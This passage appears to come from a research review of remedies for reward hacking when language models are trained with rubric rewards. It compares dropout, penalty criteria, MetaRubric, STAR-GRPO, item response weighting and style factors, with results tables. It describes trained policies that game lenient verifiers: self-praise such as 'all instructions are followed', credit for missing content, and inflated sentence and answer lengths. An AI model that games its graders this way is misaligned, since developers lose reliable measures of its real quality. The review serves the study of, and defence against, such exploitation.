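Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 31.2 on HealthBench-Hard and 67.5 on ResearchQA, both higher than the late averages with dropout. Stopping the 50% dropout run at its peak as well would shrink dropout's advantage to 0.3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.3 on ResearchQA. For the two smaller policies, the advantage would be between 0 and 2.0 points. Dropout therefore seems mainly to slow the decline, and its benefit depends on how far past the peak training continues.

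Dropout may do slightly more than delay the decline. Yang and colleagues compared runs with and without it at points where GPT-4o-mini was over-crediting them equally. At 40% over-crediting in medicine, the reference judge gave the policy 31.3 with 50% dropout and 28.5 without. At 35% in science, the scores were 52.5 and 50.8. If dropout only delayed the decline, these scores should have matched. The gap between the runs also persisted when training continued for two full passes through the prompts.

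Slowing the decline is useful when a developer can't stop training at the right moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so frequent checks with it are expensive, and a policy trained on many subjects may peak at a different step in each. A cheap warning sign such as the self-internalization gap could help find the peak, but Yang and colleagues did not compare dropout with a stopping rule.

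A fairer test of any remedy allows early stopping for both the remedy and the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions about images, saved policies every 100 steps and kept the best version from each run. When a criterion has an exact answer, one model copies the relevant value from the response without seeing the right answer, and a program checks it. A language model judges only the remaining criteria. The method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with a reward for verifiable answers alone. This comparison tests the whole rubric reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the protection against exploitation.

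### Penalties for known tricks

Other remedies target a particular fault. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, and the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. In response, they added two criteria for every prompt, which required that an answer contain no odd additions, such as long self-evaluation, and that its last sentence be complete.

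He and colleagues report that these criteria fully solved the problem and that the tricks returned without them, but they give no counts. The criteria were also unusually powerful because an answer scored 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In a weighted sum of 30 equal criteria, the same self-praise would lower the reward by only about 3%. A developer can write such a penalty only after noticing the trick.

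### Credit for content that is missing

*MetaRubric* addresses verifiers that pass a criterion when the answer lacks the required content. In one case, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer includes only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier passes it.

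To measure the problem, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had each passed a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that criterion required. When grading the edited answers, GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the target criteria it had originally passed, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%.

MetaRubric's verifier gives three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. A separate judgement that an answer is padded, incoherent or off-topic can halve the rubric's contribution to the reward. Between training stages, the method clarifies ambiguous criteria and shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing.

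The table shows accuracy scores on HealthBench-Hard. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that changes how the algorithm normalises rewards and answer lengths.

| Policy | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO by about 2.5 to 3.2 points, but Dr. GRPO achieved most of that gain without changing the rubric. The checks for content and support were not enough on their own. Keeping them but freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.17 points, to below plain GRPO. Removing only the checks lowered it by 1.22 points. Each result comes from a single run.

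*STAR-GRPO* (2026) keeps the verifier's score as the reward but uses a second, independent assessment to adjust how much each rollout influences the update. An outside judge's score was 0.317, compared with 0.271 for GRPO. The training verifier's score was slightly lower than GRPO's, at 0.549 compared with 0.564, so choosing between the two policies by verifier score alone would have selected the worse one.

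### Weighting verdicts by what they reveal

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z passes with probability

Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given a bell-curve assumption about quality.

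Suppose two criteria have equal weight and a discrimination of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other of 2. A weighted sum gives 0.5 to any answer that passes just one. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new reward is about 0.6 for passing only the hard criterion and 0.4 for passing only the easy one.

With Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO across four datasets. Two other policies did about as well with either reward, and the gains on HealthBench and ResearchQA were only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The clearest difference was that typical answers were 11% to 48% shorter, depending on the policy.

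In principle, the method could reduce the influence of an exemplar's artifact. For example, a criterion about headings would count for little if answers with headings were no better on the other criteria, but it could still count heavily if thorough answers also tended to have headings. Yazdani and colleagues' tests with artificial errors suggest a similar weakness. Their reward was more robust than a weighted sum when the errors affected particular criteria, but less robust when the verifier was lenient towards long answers.

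### Measuring style with a program

Rubric training can distort style even when the rubrics come from excellent writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used passages from public-domain novels as exemplars, including works by Nobel and Pulitzer winners. They kept revising the instructions for writing rubrics until the human passages outscored a model's attempts to continue the same stories, then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the resulting rubrics.

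The policy's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human passages score 10. But its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, past the human average of 17. To correct this, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric reward by the average of 12 scores, which a program computes from features such as sentence length and the number of commas. Each feature scores 1 if it is within one standard deviation of the human passage's value. Beyond that, the score falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations.

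| Measure | Human | Untrained | Rubric only | Rubric and style factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Style factor | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The correction cost nothing on the rubric. It was a small study, though, and it measured success with the same features that it rewarded.

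The factor also pulls the policy towards the exemplar's style. That is useful when the task is to write in an author's voice, but in medical advice it could bring back the artifacts that rubrics are supposed to leave out. A developer would then need another source for the target style, such as examples of plain writing for patients.

Li and colleagues also controlled length directly. In early experiments, models asked to write a missing section of a research paper produced up to three times as much text as the original section, and tended to score higher for it. The researchers therefore gave full credit only to answers between 88% and 115% of the human-written length, with credit falling to zero over a further 20%.

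### Which remedies have competed?

Most of these remedies have faced only a baseline without them.

| Remedy | Compared with | Source of the rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | No dropout; POW3R | RubricHub, which uses strong answers |
| Penalties for known tricks | The same rubrics without them | Prompts alone |
| MetaRubric | GRPO and three other training algorithms | Physicians, a template, or a method like RubricHub's |
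| Item response weighting | Weighted sum; POW3R; DIVA | Several datasets, one based on reference answers |
| Style factor | The same rubrics without it | Human writing contrasted with model writing |

POW3R and DIVA both adjust the weights of criteria according to how much the rollouts differ on them. POW3R is the only competing method that was compared with two of the remedies. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, it scored 27.0 late in training, below ordinary GRPO's 28.2, but in Yazdani and colleagues' experiments it beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points.

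Different measures may explain the conflict. Yazdani and colleagues counted how many rubric criteria the policies met, using GPT-5.5 as the training verifier. Yang and colleagues used a much weaker verifier and tested the policies with a different judge on different rubrics. Extra weight on the criteria that separate rollouts could speed up learning in the first setting and exploitation in the second. Yang and colleagues also used a simplified version of POW3R, so its results can't be used to compare dropout indirectly with item response weighting.

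*MetaRubric* cites Rubric Dropout but doesn't include it in the comparison, and notes that many related projects have not released their training code.

Several of these experiments used exemplar-based rubrics, but none varied the exemplars to test whether a remedy works better with some than with others. Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics, which delayed the decline without dropout, are obvious candidates for such a test. Adding dropout to both the initial and the refined rubrics would show whether the two delays are additive.
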